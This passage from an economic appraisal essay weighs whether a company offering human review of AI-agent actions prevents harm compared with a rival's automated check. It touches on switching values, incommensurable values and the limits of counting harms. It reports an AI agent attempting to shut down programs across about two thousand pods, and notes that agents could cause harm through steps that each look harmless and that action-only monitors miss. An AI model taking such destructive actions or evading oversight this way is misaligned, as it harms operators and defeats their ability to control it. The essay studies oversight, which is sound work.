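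The founder can do the same by dividing $600,000 by 310, which gives about $1,935. On these two counts, entry is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action matters more than keeping $1,935 from the developer. If the rival would have caught up after a year, five years of entry bring the developer $3 million and prevent only 110 harmful actions, so the figure rises to about $27,000. HM Treasury calls such a threshold a switching value and asks analysts to explain whether the true value is likely to lie above or below it. Analysts would have little evidence for judging that here, but people who disagree about entry can at least use the threshold to identify where they differ.

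The founder should compare the 310 harmful actions with how much $600,000 would change the risk from advanced AI, not with how important that risk is overall. HM Treasury's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should hardly affect the choice. Similarly, someone who feels that the risk from AI matters more than any number of botched tasks may mistakenly give the money all the weight, even if it would hardly change that risk.

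Sometimes she needs no exchange rate. In the case with 765 more harmful actions, entry also brings the developer more money, so anyone worried about both harm and revenue should want the company to stay out. If every customer would otherwise have used the rival, the company with a 50% catch rate prevents 400 harmful actions and adds no revenue. Entry can also reduce both. If the rival would have charged 15% more and kept the same customers, it would have earned $20.7 million from them. Entry then lowers total spending by $700,000 and prevents the 310 harmful actions.

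This kind of comparison is most useful once the company is in the market. If two versions of a product would bring in the same revenue at the same cost, and one catches more, the founder should choose that one, whether she thinks money going to the developer helps or harms the world.

Some philosophers think that certain values can't be ranked even with perfect information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career still wouldn't seem to beat the musical one. The founder may likewise find that preventing 311 harmful actions instead of 310 doesn't help her decide. Ignorance seems the likelier explanation in her case, though, because people worry about the developer's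 revenue for the harm it may eventually cause, and she may not know how much harm that is.

A founder who can't rank her options should be careful about changing course repeatedly. Suppose she worries about adding to AI revenue, and her first design prevents 310 harmful actions and adds $2 million in revenue. She switches to one that prevents 200 and adds $1 million, because she can't say it is worse. She then switches to a third that prevents 300 and adds $2.2 million, again because she can't say it is worse. But the third design is worse than the first by her own standards, since it prevents 10 fewer harmful actions and adds $200,000 more revenue. She could have avoided this by comparing each new design with the original as well as the current one.

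### What the formula leaves out

The calculation leaves out benefits. It includes the 100,000 new tasks only as a source of harm, although customers presumably pay because the work is useful. Review also costs money. If a person whose time costs $60 an hour spends a minute on each task, reviewing a million tasks costs $1 million, or about $3,200 for each of the 310 harmful actions prevented.

The formula also counts every harmful action equally, however severe. In one incident inside Anthropic, the automated check stopped an agent from shutting down programs across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and wiping out training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The formula gives that action the same weight as a badly worded email.

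Differences in severity can reverse the answer. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions would each cost $1,000 and the other ten would each cost $1 million. The company's reviewers catch 500 of the small ones and none of the large ones. The rival's check catches only 100, but these include all ten large ones. If every task would otherwise have gone to the rival, the company prevents 400 more harmful actions than the rival would have, but increases the damage from $900,000 to $10.49 million. A founder who has records of severity should add up the costs of the harmful actions instead of counting them.

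Records are little help in estimating the risk of very rare disasters. If an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in ten million tasks, a product that handles a million tasks a year will probably go several years without one. An experiment with a thousand testers can't measure how often people would catch such an action unless the researchers plant one. HM Treasury warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture these risks. A founder may reasonably refuse to let the AI take some actions at all, even if the average result looks good.

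Finally, some harms can't be caught because nobody can see them. Whether a command is dangerous may depend on facts that aren't on the screen. In the game described by scalex.dev, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays a settings file. The command is harmless for many programmers but exposes the passwords of those who store them in that file. An agent could also do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic notes that a check on actions alone would miss this, although someone reading the model's reasoning might notice. If the AI also causes 500 harms a year that neither product can detect, the 10% of tasks that are new account for 50 of them, and the company's true reduction is 260 instead of 310.
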